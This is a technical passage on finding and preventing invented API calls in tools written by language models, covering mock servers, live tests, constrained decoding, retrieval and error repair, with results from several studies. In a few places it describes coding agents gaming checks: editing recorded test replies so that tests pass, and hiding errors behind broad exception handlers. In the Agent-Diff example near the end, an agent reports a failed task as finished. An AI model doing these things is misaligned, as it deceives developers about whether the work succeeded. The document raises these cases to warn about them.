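A stand-in can expose an invented name only if its own names come from somewhere other than the tool's author. Having the same model write the test in a new conversation is not enough, because models often repeat an invented name, as Spracklen and colleagues found with package names. A different model is better, but it may invent the same name.

Whether a stand-in is sound depends on the source of its names, not on who types them. A model can write a sound mock if it copies the paths and fields from the provider's documentation, but a recording loses its value if a coding agent edits it. A cassette is an ordinary text file, so an agent trying to make a test pass can change a saved path or write a whole reply that the service never sent. Developers should therefore review changes to recordings as carefully as changes to the tool.

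The rule also applies to tools generated from a specification. If a program generates both the tool and the mock server from the same OpenAPI file, the two will agree even where the file is wrong. Most of the AutoMCP calls that failed against the real services would probably have passed against a server built from the same files. A mock server can check credentials only as far as the file describes them. A wrong server address would also go unnoticed, because the test replaces it with a local one. Interception records the full URL, so it can reveal a wrong address, but only if the developer has a correct one to compare it with.

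An outdated stand-in may reject a call to a new endpoint or accept a call to one that the service has removed. The specification that WAPIIBench used for Slack still lacked a change that Slack had announced in October 2017. Recordings also go out of date. A test with a recorded request that includes Google's deprecated "userIp" parameter will keep passing after Google removes the parameter, until someone makes a new recording.

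## Testing against the live API

A live test sends the request to the real service or the provider's sandbox instead of a stand-in that may be outdated. The real service or sandbox rejects an invented path even if the test contains the same path. Only a live test can show whether the server address and credentials work, whether the server uses or ignores a parameter, and whether a write changes the right data.

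### From read-only calls to writes

The order below starts with the requests that can do the least harm.

1. Create a separate account that holds only test data, and a token with the fewest permissions the tool needs.
2. Use the provider's sandbox if there is one. Stripe's *Error codes* describes a strict separation, in which test keys work only with test data and live keys only with live data. A test with the wrong key therefore fails instead of charging a customer.
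3. Run the tools that only read, using a token that can only read. If one of them fails for lack of permission, it may be sending a write.
4. Run each tool that writes, then fetch the record with a separate request and compare it with what the tool was supposed to write.
5. Delete everything the test created, and check that it is gone.

For the `create_calendar` function from the first section, the last two steps could look like this. `AUTH` stands for the header with the token, which now needs permission to create and delete calendars.

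```python
created = create_calendar("api-test-7f3a", "Asia/Tokyo")
url = CALENDAR_API + "/calendars/" + created["id"]
try:
    saved = requests.get(url, headers=AUTH).json()
    assert saved["summary"] == "api-test-7f3a"
    assert saved["timeZone"] == "Asia/Tokyo"
finally:
    requests.delete(url, headers=AUTH).raise_for_status()
```

The time zone should differ from the account's default. If the tool sent a misspelled `timezone` and the server ignored it, the new calendar might get the default time zone, and a test that expected the default would pass. The `finally` block deletes the calendar even if a comparison fails.

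A final read should then return an error. For calendar events, a second delete request can also confirm the deletion, since Google's *Handle API errors* lists status 410 ("Gone") for an attempt to delete an event that no longer exists.

Khan, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs*, found a fault by updating a record and reading it back. Their test created a pet in PetStore, a demonstration API, sent an update to change its status from "available" to "sold", and fetched the pet again. The status had not changed, although the update had not returned an error code, which would have stopped the test. The test checked only that the new status differed from the old one. Checking that the new status was "sold" would also catch an update that saves the wrong value.

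A live test can fail even when neither the tool nor the service is at fault. Khan and colleagues had language models write tests, then inspected the failures by hand. They attributed 21% of the 117 failures on PetStore and 43% of the 204 on a stricter user-management API to the test itself, often because it was based on a wrong assumption about the required data.

### Success codes for failed calls

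ToolFactory counted a tool as working if the server returned status 200 and GPT-4o rated the content acceptable. The status code alone is weaker evidence because some services report errors inside a successful HTTP response.

Slack documents this for its Web API. Every response contains a field called `ok`, which is true or false, and a failed call adds a short error code:

```json
{"ok": false, "error": "missing_scope"}
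```

The HTTP status of such a response can still be 200, as bundle.social's *Error reference* warns developers who send messages through Slack. Adding `response.raise_for_status()` to the tool would therefore not help. The tool has to check the field itself:

```python
data = response.json()
if not data["ok"]:
    raise RuntimeError(data["error"])
```

A call can also succeed despite a problem. The response then has `ok` set to true and contains a `warning`, which a test should record.

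Developers can test this error handling without causing a real failure. Slack's *api.test method* page describes a call that needs no permissions and returns whatever error the caller requests. If the tool's request code makes this call with `error=my_error`, the tool should report a failure.

Amazon's storage service S3 has a similar problem for a different reason. AWS's *CopyObject* explains that status 200 means the service has accepted a copy request, and that an error during copying appears later in the body of the same response. AWS advises developers to read the whole body before treating the copy as successful. Its SDKs do this automatically, but a tool that sends the HTTP request directly needs its own check.

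Automated testing programs can also make the mistake of relying on status codes. *RESTest*, one of the programs in *Empirical Comparison of Black-box Test Case Generation Tools for RESTful APIs* (2021), checks that an invalid request gets a status outside the 200s and a valid one gets a status outside the 400s. For an API like Slack's, such a rule could misjudge many rejected requests.

### Parameters that the server ignores

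A server can reply successfully without using every parameter it was sent. In the earlier example, a tool sent `state` to a task-management service that expected `status`, and the service returned every task.

A simple control is to add a deliberately meaningless parameter and see whether the server objects. Here is how the control might work for a project with 12 open and 28 closed tasks:

```
GET /tasks?project=7                   200, 40 tasks
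GET /tasks?project=7&zzqx=open         200, 40 tasks
GET /tasks?project=7&state=open        200, 40 tasks
GET /tasks?project=7&status=open       200, 12 tasks
GET /tasks?project=7&status=closed     200, 28 tasks
```

The second request shows that this server ignores unknown names, so the third would succeed whether or not the API supports `state`. The last two show that `status` works, because changing its value changes the result. The test data must include both kinds of task, or a working filter could look like an ignored one.

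If the server rejects a made-up name such as `zzqx`, its acceptance of another name is better evidence that the name exists. Stripe has an error code for such rejections, `parameter_unknown`. But the server may recognise a name and still not do what the developer expects, so comparing results is worthwhile whether or not the server rejects `zzqx`.

The meaningless name used as a control should have an ordinary form, because some servers reject names with unusual characters. Slack, for example, has an error code for malformed names. A control run on one method also may not apply to others. Slack's test method accepts `foo=bar` and returns it to the caller, but it is designed to return what it receives, so the result does not show how other Slack methods treat unknown names.

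The test also needs working credentials. Ankatech's API, as described in *Unknown Query Parameter*, checks for unknown parameters only after checking the caller's permissions, so a caller without access gets a 401 or 403 whether or not the parameter exists. The same request must therefore succeed without the extra parameter before the parameter is tested.

The control is necessary because services follow opposite rules for unknown parameters. OpenDev's *Add guideline for invalid query parameters*, written for the OpenStack cloud platform, tells developers to return a 400 error for an unknown parameter and never to ignore it silently. In *Unsupported search parameters*, a discussion of FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, Grieve and Donnelly (2016) favoured leaving servers more freedom. Grieve explained that FHIR tells servers not to reject a search because of unknown parameters.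 If a server recognises a parameter but doesn't support it, it may refuse the search or ignore the parameter and show this in a link in the reply.

A FHIR client can ask a server to treat invalid query parameters more strictly by sending the header `Prefer: handling=strict`, as Yunwei Wang pointed out in the discussion *When an invalid query parameter variable is attempted* (Wang, Cox and Moesel, 2020). Whether this works depends on the server, so a test of the header also needs to include a meaningless parameter to see whether the server rejects it.

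Testers sometimes don't know how many results an API request should return. Segura, Parejo and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*, solve this by comparing the results of related requests. For example, a YouTube search for videos within 20 km of New York should return a subset of the videos within 50 km. They wrote 60 such rules for the APIs of Spotify and YouTube and ran 4,720 tests. These revealed 11 problems in the live services, 10 of which the providers confirmed or other users reproduced.

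The subset rule needs a small change when it is used to check a tool. If the server ignores the distance, both searches return the same videos and the rule still holds, because every set is a subset of itself. The test therefore needs at least one record that the narrower search must exclude. It must also compare complete lists, since many services return results in pages.

### A 404 with several possible causes

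A 404 can have causes other than an invented endpoint. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* lists several, among them a private repository that the caller is not allowed to see, a mistyped URL (including one with an unnecessary trailing slash), and a real path called with the wrong method. Google returns 404 both for a calendar that never existed and for one that the user cannot access.

Tokens with minimal permissions make this ambiguity more common. A developer can usually resolve it with a few comparisons:

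1. Look up the method and path in the provider's documentation. If they are not there, the model probably invented the endpoint.
2. Send a simple request that is known to work, using the same token. If it fails, the problem is probably the token.
3. Call the doubtful endpoint for a record that the test account owns. If this works, the endpoint exists and the earlier failure concerned the record or access to it.
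4. Call an obviously made-up path and compare the two error responses, including their headers.

The fourth comparison works because an error response may show that the server recognised the endpoint. In *404s for any authed request on REST API*, a forum post from 2021, a user could not fetch a private GitHub repository. The error message linked to the documentation for fetching a repository, and when the user sent a token, the response headers listed `repo` as the permission the endpoint accepts. A server could hardly give such specific information about an endpoint that does not exist. The token already had the `repo` permission, so the remaining possible causes were the repository's name and the token's access to that repository.

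GitHub now also lists the permissions an endpoint requires for newer types of token in a header, `X-Accepted-GitHub-Permissions`. Slack's error codes make the distinction easier, because a missing permission has its own code, `missing_scope`.

A coding agent that assumes every 404 means the path was invented may replace a correct path with an invented one. Google suggests waiting and retrying after a 404, which may help if a record is temporarily unavailable but won't make an invented path work.

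### Errors by the tool and errors by the agent

In the tests described so far, the developer chooses the inputs. In normal use, an agent chooses them from a user's request, and it can make mistakes even if the tool is correct. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) compares direct API calls with calls by agents. The comparison covers 88 API operations from three business applications: Freshservice (support tickets), Dun & Bradstreet (company data) and Salesloft (sales).

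Their framework works as follows:

1. A program turns each operation in an OpenAPI specification into a tool, with a description and an input schema. It takes the credentials from a settings file.
2. A language model writes test inputs. Some cases contain only the required parameters, some contain all of them, and others contain a selection that the model makes.
3. Another step turns each set of inputs into a request in plain English, using either a prompted model or a small model trained for the purpose.
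4. The framework sends the original inputs directly to the API and saves the result as the reference.
5. An agent receives the English request and has to pick the right tool from a group of similar ones, fill in the inputs and interpret the reply.
6. The framework compares the two runs and classifies any errors.

This produced 747 test cases. To compare two agent models from 2024, Bandlamudi and colleagues kept the 629 cases whose English request accurately conveyed the inputs. The table shows the share of cases with each kind of error, and one case can have several.

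| Error | Mistral Large | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 3% | 1% |
| Repeated calls without progress | 2% | 3% |
| Wrong parameter value | 18% | 44% |
| Wrong parameter type | 20% | 45% |
| Invented parameter | 1% | 8% |
| Missing parameter | 9% | 19% |
| Reply too long for the model | 1% | 0% |
| Output that could not be parsed | 4% | 2% |
| Access error | 1% | 1% |
| Server error | 1% | 1% |
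| **No error** | **53%** | **35%** |

Most of the errors were in the inputs the agent supplied. Some may have been harmless, because the comparison was strict. For example, passing "John Doe" when the request contained "john doe" counted as a wrong value, although many services would treat the two names as the same.

Agents also invent parameters at this stage. One agent sent `show_assigned_departments` when the tool's parameter was `cansee_assigned_department`. The agent made this mistake while calling the tool, so correcting the tool's request code would not help.

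Better tool descriptions might reduce these errors. In 134 cases for Freshservice, adding an example input to each tool's description raised the share of cases without errors from 11% to 76%. Invented parameters fell from 21% of cases to 1%. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the same method produced the examples and the test inputs. In one case, the agent sent a ticket's status and priority as numbers, which counted as an error. With the example, it sent them as text, which counted as correct. Part of the improvement may therefore come from matching the test's answers rather than meeting the service's requirements.

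Natural wording made the task harder. Among requests that conveyed the inputs accurately, 92% of those scoring 2 out of 5 for fluency led to no error, compared with 65% of those scoring 5. The low-scoring requests mostly listed parameters one after another. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the overall success rates of 53% and 35%, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures. A developer who tests an agent only with parameter lists will probably overestimate how well it handles real users' requests.

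The framework compares the API with the agent but does not run the tool by itself. A fault in the tool's code could therefore look like a mistake by the agent. Calling the tool from a short script with the same inputs separates the two:

| Direct request | Tool called by a script | Tool called by an agent | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Credentials, documentation or the service |
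| Works | Fails | Fails | The tool's code |
| Works | Works | Fails | The agent's inputs or the tool's description |

The developer should write the direct request from the provider's documentation. If the developer copies the tool's request instead, an invented name will make all three runs fail.

### Costs, limits and side effects

Live tests count against request limits and sometimes cost money. Segura and colleagues note that Spotify and YouTube limit how many calls each user can make per day. AWS charges for copy requests and may also charge for retrieving the data or moving it between regions.

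Testing one tool with the steps above takes perhaps ten requests, so a server with 30 tools would need about 300. A program that generates its own tests needs a firm limit. Khan and colleagues limited each session to 1,000 requests and 30 minutes.

A test that exceeds a rate limit can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. GitHub and Google may both respond with a 403, which otherwise suggests a missing permission. Google gives the actual reason in the response body. GitHub sets the header `x-ratelimit-remaining` to 0 when a caller has used up the main allowance. GitHub may also ban an application that keeps sending requests while over the limit, so the test should wait as long as the response specifies.

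Deleting a test record doesn't undo all the effects of creating it. A colleague may already have read a test message, and a guest may already have received a calendar invitation. Test messages should go to a channel with no other members, and test events should have no real guests.

A failed write may still have changed data. Slack, for example, warns that part of an operation may have succeeded before an internal error. A test that repeats the request could post the same message twice, so it should first check what the failed attempt did.

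### Repeated tests after release

A tool can pass every test and later stop working because the provider has changed the API. On 1 October 2025, AWS stopped letting S3 users grant access by email address. Requests that use this feature now receive an HTTP 405 error, which usually means the request used the wrong method. A developer who sees only the error could easily conclude that a model had invented the call, even though the call was correct when the tool was written.

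Changes can also affect results without causing an error. Segura and colleagues found that the same Spotify album search reported 21 matches with 20 results per page and 27 matches with 50 per page. Spotify's developers traced this to a side effect of an earlier fix. A tool that used the search correctly would have started to miss albums even though its own code had not changed.

Some providers let the caller choose a dated version of the API. A GitHub request can include a header such as `X-GitHub-Api-Version: 2026-03-10`, and an example in Stripe's *Create a Checkout Session* uses the version `2026-10-28.endive`. A tool should request the version it was tested with. Also running the tests against the newest version gives the developer time to prepare for changes. But a fixed version does not protect against every change, since the provider can still fix a bug, withdraw a feature or retire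 the version.

A reasonable schedule is to run a few read-only tests every day and the write tests less often, in a sandbox if possible. The tests should also record warnings, because a call to an operation that the provider plans to remove may still succeed.

A scheduled test can fail even when the tool's code is correct, because the service is down or the test's token has expired. On GitHub, an expired token can produce a 404. Each run should begin with a simple request that is known to work. If that request succeeds but a tool that worked the day before now gets a 404, the developer should compare the call with the provider's current documentation.

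## Restricting generation to documented calls and repairing from errors

The specification used to detect invented calls in finished code can also help while a model is writing. A program can put the relevant part of the specification into the prompt, use it to block wrong names token by token, or report violations to the model and ask for a correction. Maninger and colleagues tested the first two methods on web requests in their July 2026 follow-up. Other researchers have tested correction, including by coding agents that run their own code.

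### Blocking tokens that leave the specification

Constrained decoding sets the probability of some possible next tokens to zero, so the model has to choose from the rest. To apply this to web requests, Maninger and colleagues wrote a program that translates an OpenAPI specification into regular expressions, which are patterns that a text either matches or does not. It works roughly like this:

1. Turn every endpoint into a pattern and group the patterns by HTTP method.
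2. When the model has written `axios.post(`, activate the patterns for POST.
3. Add each candidate token to the text so far, and check whether the result could still grow into a match.
4. Set the probability of every token that fails to zero, and let the model choose.
5. Once the URL is complete, switch to the pattern for that endpoint's parameters.

Suppose the task is to create a secondary calendar, and the model has written `axios.post('https://www.googleapis.com/calendar/v3/`. In a shortened specification with three POST endpoints, the pattern for the rest of the URL would be the following, with spaces added for readability:

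```
( calendars | calendars/[^/']+/events | users/me/calendarList ) '
```

The vertical bars separate the alternatives, and `[^/']+` stands for any calendar identifier. The table shows one possible continuation, with made-up tokens and probabilities.

| Written so far | Most probable next tokens | Blocked | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `users` 50%, `calendars` 40%, `events` 10% | `events` | `users` |
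| `users` | `/me` 95%, `/primary` 5% | `/primary` | `/me` |
| `users/me` | `/calendar` 90%, `/events` 10% | `/events` | `/calendar` |
| `users/me/calendar` | `s` 92%, `List` 8% | `s` | `List` |
| `users/me/calendarList` | `'` 99% | none of these | `'` |

The constraint stops the model from writing `/users/me/calendars`, the invented endpoint from the first section, but the model writes `/users/me/calendarList` instead, which exists but adds an existing calendar to the user's list. The check tests only whether the text so far can still become some legal URL. By the time it blocks the `s`, the model has already written `/users/me/calendar` and can't go back to write `/calendars`.

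The patterns for parameters are more complicated because parameters can come in any order. They track which parameters the model has already written, block duplicates, and block the closing bracket until all required parameters are present. In the example, if the file marks "id" as required, the model has to supply an identifier for a calendar that does not exist yet.

The patterns also enforce data types, but not ranges or formats, so a number that is too large gets through. If the model passes a variable instead of a literal value, the constraint cannot control what the variable contains.

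### Retrieving compact endpoint descriptions

Retrieval gives the model the relevant documentation before it writes code, but doesn't restrict what it can write. Ordinary retrieval systems cut documents into pieces of a fixed length, which could separate a parameter from the endpoint it belongs to. Maninger and colleagues instead made one piece per endpoint and copied in any shared definitions, such as the API's login method.

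A small model converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the search returns the endpoints closest to the task description. The right endpoint came first for 75.7% of the tasks and was among the first five for 95.2%. The prompt then included all five, in a compact format based on TypeScript type declarations. For the calendar request, a description in this style might look like this:

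```typescript
// POST /calendars
// Creates a secondary calendar
type CreateCalendarRequest = {
  body: {
    summary: string       // Title of the calendar
    timeZone?: string     // Time zone of the calendar
  }
  header: {
    Authorization?: string
  }
}
```

A question mark after a name means the parameter is optional. The researchers also tried JSON and YAML, but both needed more tokens for the same information. They cut off the retrieved text at 8,000 characters to fit it into the prompts of older models.

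### Results on web requests

The study compared four settings: no help, retrieval, constrained decoding, and both. It tested the 24 open models on the 395 original WAPIIBench tasks and the 28 tasks from GitHub, each with and without the endpoint supplied. The table shows the average change in correct calls relative to no help.

| | Retrieval | Constrained decoding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, full completion | +113% | +209% | +332% |
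| Original tasks, endpoint supplied | −3% | +143% | +111% |
| GitHub tasks, full completion | almost none | +69% | +74% |
| GitHub tasks, endpoint supplied | almost none | +18% | +14% |

These percentages make the gains look larger than they were, because they appear to be averages of each model's relative change. StarCoder 1B went from 3% to 22% of tasks with retrieval, which counts as a gain of 562%, while Code Llama 70B went from 30% to 42%, a gain of about 40%. (The paper also gives the first figure in the table as 100%. The difference seems to depend on whether the average includes CodeT5+ 6B, which fell to zero.)

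The average score in full completion was 13% without help, 22% with retrieval and 28% with constrained decoding. The 28% average includes seven models that had solved nothing before because their code did not run. Among the 16 models that had solved some tasks without help and could use constrained decoding, the average rose from 12% to 32%.

Constrained decoding, by design, removed every invented endpoint and parameter from the requests. On the original tasks, it also raised every model's score in both setups. With the endpoint supplied, the average rose from 26% to 57%. Code Llama 70B reached 72%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o without constrained decoding. But on the GitHub tasks, 6 of 23 models did worse in full completion and 3 with the endpoint supplied.

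Restricting generation also reduced the share of code that ran, from 92% to 81% in full completion on the original tasks, excluding models that had produced no runnable code. Maninger and colleagues suggest that forcing a model away from the tokens it rates most likely can distort what it writes next.

Retrieval also reduced invented calls, but the model could still ignore or misuse the documentation. On the original tasks, retrieval cut invented endpoints by 82% and calls with invented parameters by 60%. Yet it hardly changed the number of correct calls when the endpoint was supplied, because the models added parameters the task did not need. For StarCoder2 15B, the share of invented arguments fell from 14% to 4%, but the share of legal but unnecessary ones rose from 6% to 19%.

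A typical example is Asana's `opt_pretty`, an optional parameter that makes replies easier for people to read. Every Asana endpoint accepts it, so it appeared in all five retrieved descriptions, and models often copied it. Like Google's `prettyPrint`, it makes a call count as wrong but is usually harmless in a real tool, so retrieval may lower real quality less than it lowers the scores.

With retrieval, GPT-4o mini chose the right endpoint in 91% of the tasks instead of 49%, but its share of correct calls fell from 39% to 37%. When it named an argument correctly, it gave the right value 81% of the time, down from 96% without retrieval. With the same documentation, GPT-4o's share of correct calls rose from 58% to 66%.

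Combining the two methods produced the highest full-completion score on the original tasks. DeepSeek-Coder 33B solved 17% with neither method, 24% with retrieval, 46% with constrained decoding and 67% with both. Retrieval helped it find the right endpoint, and the constraint kept the request legal. When the endpoint was supplied, adding retrieval to constrained decoding lowered the average by 14%, because the models again included needless parameters. On the GitHub tasks, the best full-completion score with both methods was 71%, the same as Code Llama 70B had achieved with neither.

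Maninger and colleagues recommend always using constrained decoding for web requests, but using retrieval only after testing it with the model in question. Their recommendation on constrained decoding seems too strong, given the losses on the GitHub tasks and the restrictions described below.

### Where the constraint does not help

A model blocked from calling an invented endpoint may still choose the wrong real one. Without constrained decoding, 59% of Code Llama 70B's runnable requests went to the right endpoint, 27% to an invented one and 14% to a real but wrong one. With constrained decoding, 71% went to the right endpoint and 29% to a real but wrong one. Constrained decoding therefore roughly doubled the share of requests with a wrong endpoint that a check against the specification cannot detect, much as in the calendar example.

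Constrained decoding can make a tool more dangerous as well as more accurate, because a request to a real path may change the wrong data. Developers who use it therefore need to check more carefully that requests match the task, particularly requests that write or delete data.

The method also depends on the quality of the specification. Notion's file omits a required version header, so a strict constraint would prevent the model from writing the header even if it would otherwise have done so, and every call would fail.

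Constrained decoding also requires control over how the model chooses tokens. A developer who runs an open model has this control, but the provider of a closed model usually returns only the finished text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The researchers therefore could not apply their constraints to GPT-4o. Some providers run constrained decoding on their own servers, but usually for JSON output rather than program code.

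Slower generation is a smaller problem. The researchers' unoptimised program reduced StarCoder2's output from about 30 tokens per second to 7 for Asana and Slack and 10 for the two Google services, but they note that other programs do the same kind of checking with almost no delay.

### Constraining calls to a project's own functions

Constraints can also come from source code, which is useful for functions that no public documentation covers. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes MARIN, a system that takes constraints from the source code of Java projects. In one example, a program needs to check whether a simulated character will react, using an object called `reaction`. The right method is `willReact`, but Code Llama 7B wrote `getReact`, which does not exist.

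MARIN first analyses the project to find the methods that are valid at that point in the code. It then splits their names into tokens and arranges them in a tree, where names with the same beginning share a branch:

```
set ─ React
    ─ CurrentActivity
will ─ React
```

At each step, the model may choose only a token that continues one of the branches. It can start with `get` only if a valid method name begins with `get`. After the name, MARIN also checks whether the method takes arguments, but not which ones.

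The system also puts the valid methods and an outline of the related files into the prompt. The researchers tested the system with six open models on 416 calls from 98 recent projects. The table shows averages for the 221 calls in the first half of a function. The third row is calculated from the reported effect of switching off the constraint.

| Setting | Calls with something invented | Exactly right |
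|---|---|---|
| Unfinished function only | 70% | 25% |
| Similar code from the project added | 56% | 38% |
| Valid methods and file outlines added | 29% | 67% |
| The same, with constrained decoding | 17% | 76% |

As in CloudAPIBench, better information in the prompt accounted for most of the improvement, and the constraint added a smaller but useful amount. The remaining 17% is surprising for a system that allows only valid names, and may come from gaps in the list of methods or rough handling of arguments.

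MARIN was also effective on 109 calls from internal projects at Huawei, where several of the researchers work. With one of Huawei's models, the share of calls containing something invented fell from 85% to 25%, compared with 61% when the prompt contained similar code. The average delay in the public test was about 0.02 seconds per call, but this was measured on one short call at a time.

### Checking afterwards and trying again

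A simpler approach is to let the model write freely, check the output, and send any errors back with a request to try again. This works with closed models because it needs only their finished text. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) compared this approach with constrained decoding for JSON, the format of most request bodies and tool calls.

The study used 9,558 real JSON schemas, which describe the fields and values that a piece of JSON may contain. A schema counted as covered if the model produced JSON that satisfied it. The retry method allowed up to five further attempts.

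| Method | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's constrained output | 50% in 1.7 s | 78% in 1.9 s |
| First attempt without constraints | 86% | 91% |
| After retries with error messages | 94% in 3.6 s | 98% in 3.1 s |

Unconstrained generation covered more schemas than constrained decoding, even on the first attempt. Many schemas contain rules that the common constraint programs do not support, such as requiring a field only when another has a certain value, or limiting a number to a range. An ordinary validator can check these rules because it runs on the finished JSON.

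The gap was much smaller for simple schemas. On a subset of function-call schemas, constrained output from GPT-5 nano covered 97% and retries covered 99%. A developer whose tool takes a few plain parameters would therefore notice little difference, but a complicated request body could cause trouble.

The error messages contributed less than the extra attempts. When the researchers discarded each invalid answer and simply asked again, coverage reached 94% for GPT-5 nano and 97% for Gemini. The messages helped most on the hardest schemas, where they raised coverage by up to about six percentage points.

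These results are compatible with those of Maninger and colleagues because the two studies tested different kinds of models. Lee and colleagues tested newer models that can follow instructions, and each model had the schema its output needed to satisfy. The base models in WAPIIBench had often not learned the right names and could not have made much use of an error message. Valid JSON can also contain the wrong identifier or describe the wrong action, which *Good-Enough Structured Generation* did not measure.

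Mali tested repair on the 7,784 AWS tasks described earlier, in a master's project at San José State University, and compared it with other remedies:

| Method | Tasks that passed the check |
|---|---|
| No help | 84.8% |
| Repair based on the check's errors | 96.6% |
| Short API descriptions only where a trained model predicts a need | 97.97% |
| Short API descriptions for every task | 98.4% |
| Selected descriptions, followed by repair | 98.63% |

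Repair alone fixed more than three-quarters of the failures and added little to the cost. Providing descriptions for every task worked slightly better but cost far more. The combination in the last row cost 1.16 times as much as providing no help and left about 107 of the 7,784 tasks with an error, compared with about 1,180 at the start.

The same check guided the repairs and graded the results, so the pass rates show only that the calls were legal. A repair can pass by replacing an invented operation with a real one that does something else. However, most of the original failures involved parameters, where the operation is already chosen and the right correction is easier to find.

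Repair also needs a reliable check. GPT-5 mini's warnings are often false, and Tileria and colleagues point out that a repair program relying on them would throw away correct code.

### Coding agents that run their own code

A coding agent combines these methods. It can search the documentation, write a call, run it, read the error and try again, often many times. No published study seems to have counted how many invented web calls remain in a finished tool after this process. *SCCGBench* (2026), which checks whether generated code reaches a real host, path and method, could provide such a count if someone used it to test agents.

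The closest evidence comes from *Agent-Diff*, for which Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built working copies of the APIs of Slack, Google Calendar, Box (file storage) and Linear (project management). Agents had up to 40 turns to complete each of 224 tasks by writing and running short scripts. The tasks required about five API calls on average. A run passed only if the data afterwards contained all the expected changes and no others.

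Without documentation, pass rates for the nine models ranged from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 76% for DeepSeek-V3.2. That is a strong result for tasks with several calls, given that GPT-4o solved about 60% of the single-call tasks in WAPIIBench. But these models are also newer than GPT-4o, so the comparison does not show how much being able to retry helped.

Documentation for the right service raised the average pass rate by 7 percentage points. The effect was largest for Box's endpoints for shared collections called hubs, which most of the models could not have learned because Box introduced them in July 2025, after those models' training data ended. On hub tasks, documentation raised the average score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, by 19 points, compared with 3 points on other Box tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about 32 points on the hub tasks and nothing on the others.

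Trial and error was therefore a poor substitute for documentation when the endpoint was new. An agent can learn from a 404 error that the path it guessed is wrong, but not what the correct path is.

Pysklo and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash classify the errors in 4,032 runs. Runs with the right documentation recovered from 55% of execution errors, such as faulty code or a badly formatted request. Endpoint errors include both invented endpoints and real ones that do not suit the task. No run labelled with an endpoint error passed, with or without documentation. With documentation, only 0.5% of runs had such an error.

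The zero may overstate how hard it is to recover from these errors. Gemini may have applied the label mainly to runs where the wrong endpoint determined the outcome, and missed runs where the agent quickly found another. The pattern still makes sense, because correcting a call's syntax doesn't help when the agent has chosen the wrong operation.

Agents tended to score higher in runs where they looked up a correct value and lower in runs where they repeated the same request. These are only correlations, since difficult tasks also cause more repeated requests.

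### Recovery from missing names

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures on recovery, but for Python projects rather than web APIs. The study searched 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, for commands that referred to something missing, such as a file, package or function. It found at least one such command in 44% of the runs, and 42% of these commands involved missing packages, modules or names in code.

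The researchers followed 1,606 of these errors. In 70% of cases, the agent later ran the intended command successfully, after a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 30%, it never tried the command again, and the run eventually failed.

Many of the commands were temporary scripts that an agent wrote to reproduce a bug and could abandon, so the 30% does not measure the share of invented calls that remain in finished code. It does show that an agent may not act on a Python error even when the message includes the missing module's name.

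Before each command runs, StateMirror extracts the files, modules and names that the command needs, looks for them in the project, and reports any that are missing to the agent. Agents corrected more than 95% of the commands it flagged. On 79 tasks, the checks reduced running time by 16% and token use by 12%, but did not increase the number of tasks solved. An earlier warning mainly saves time when the error already produces a clear message.

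StateMirror found only 72% of the faulty commands in a separate test. It has no information about outside services, but the same design would work for web requests if the requests were checked against the service's specification.

How much an error message helps depends on what it contains. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with robot-control programs in which one message reads "the previous program called functions that do not exist" and includes an instruction to use only documented functions. It does not name the function, so the model has to find the mistake itself. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) argues that services should return instructions for correcting a request, because an agent that receives a generic error code has to guess. In the task-management example, a useful reply would identify `state` as an invalid parameter and give `status`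 as the correct one.

### Errors that produce no message

An agent can respond only to a problem it notices. In one *Agent-Diff* task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files in a Box hub without documentation. It did not know about hubs, so it tried an older feature called collections. Its request to change a file returned only `null`, and the list of collections contained only "Favorites". The agent then reported that it had finished. With the documentation, it used the right endpoints and then checked the hub's contents.

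The table applies the same reasoning to errors from earlier sections.

| Error | What the agent sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented function in a Python SDK | An error that names the function | The message itself |
| Invented path | A 404, which may also mean a missing record | The documentation |
| Invented parameter that the server ignores | Status 200 and ordinary data | A check against the specification |
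| Invented reply field, read with `get` | An empty result | The complete reply |
| Real endpoint that does the wrong thing | Status 200 | A second request that reads the changed data |
| Invented call in a branch that did not run | Nothing | A static check |
| Invented call that matches an invented mock | A passing test | A stand-in based on the provider's documentation |

Allowing more attempts does not help with the last five rows, because the agent sees no error and has no reason to try again. The developer can add checks that make these errors visible. For `create_calendar`, the developer could require the agent to compare every request with Google's specification, print the complete reply, and fetch the new calendar before it reports success.

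The agent also needs a way to stop when it cannot find the right call. If it has to make the error disappear, it can hide it with a broad exception handler or a default value. Instructing the agent to report the unresolved call, with the request and the server's reply, keeps the error visible.
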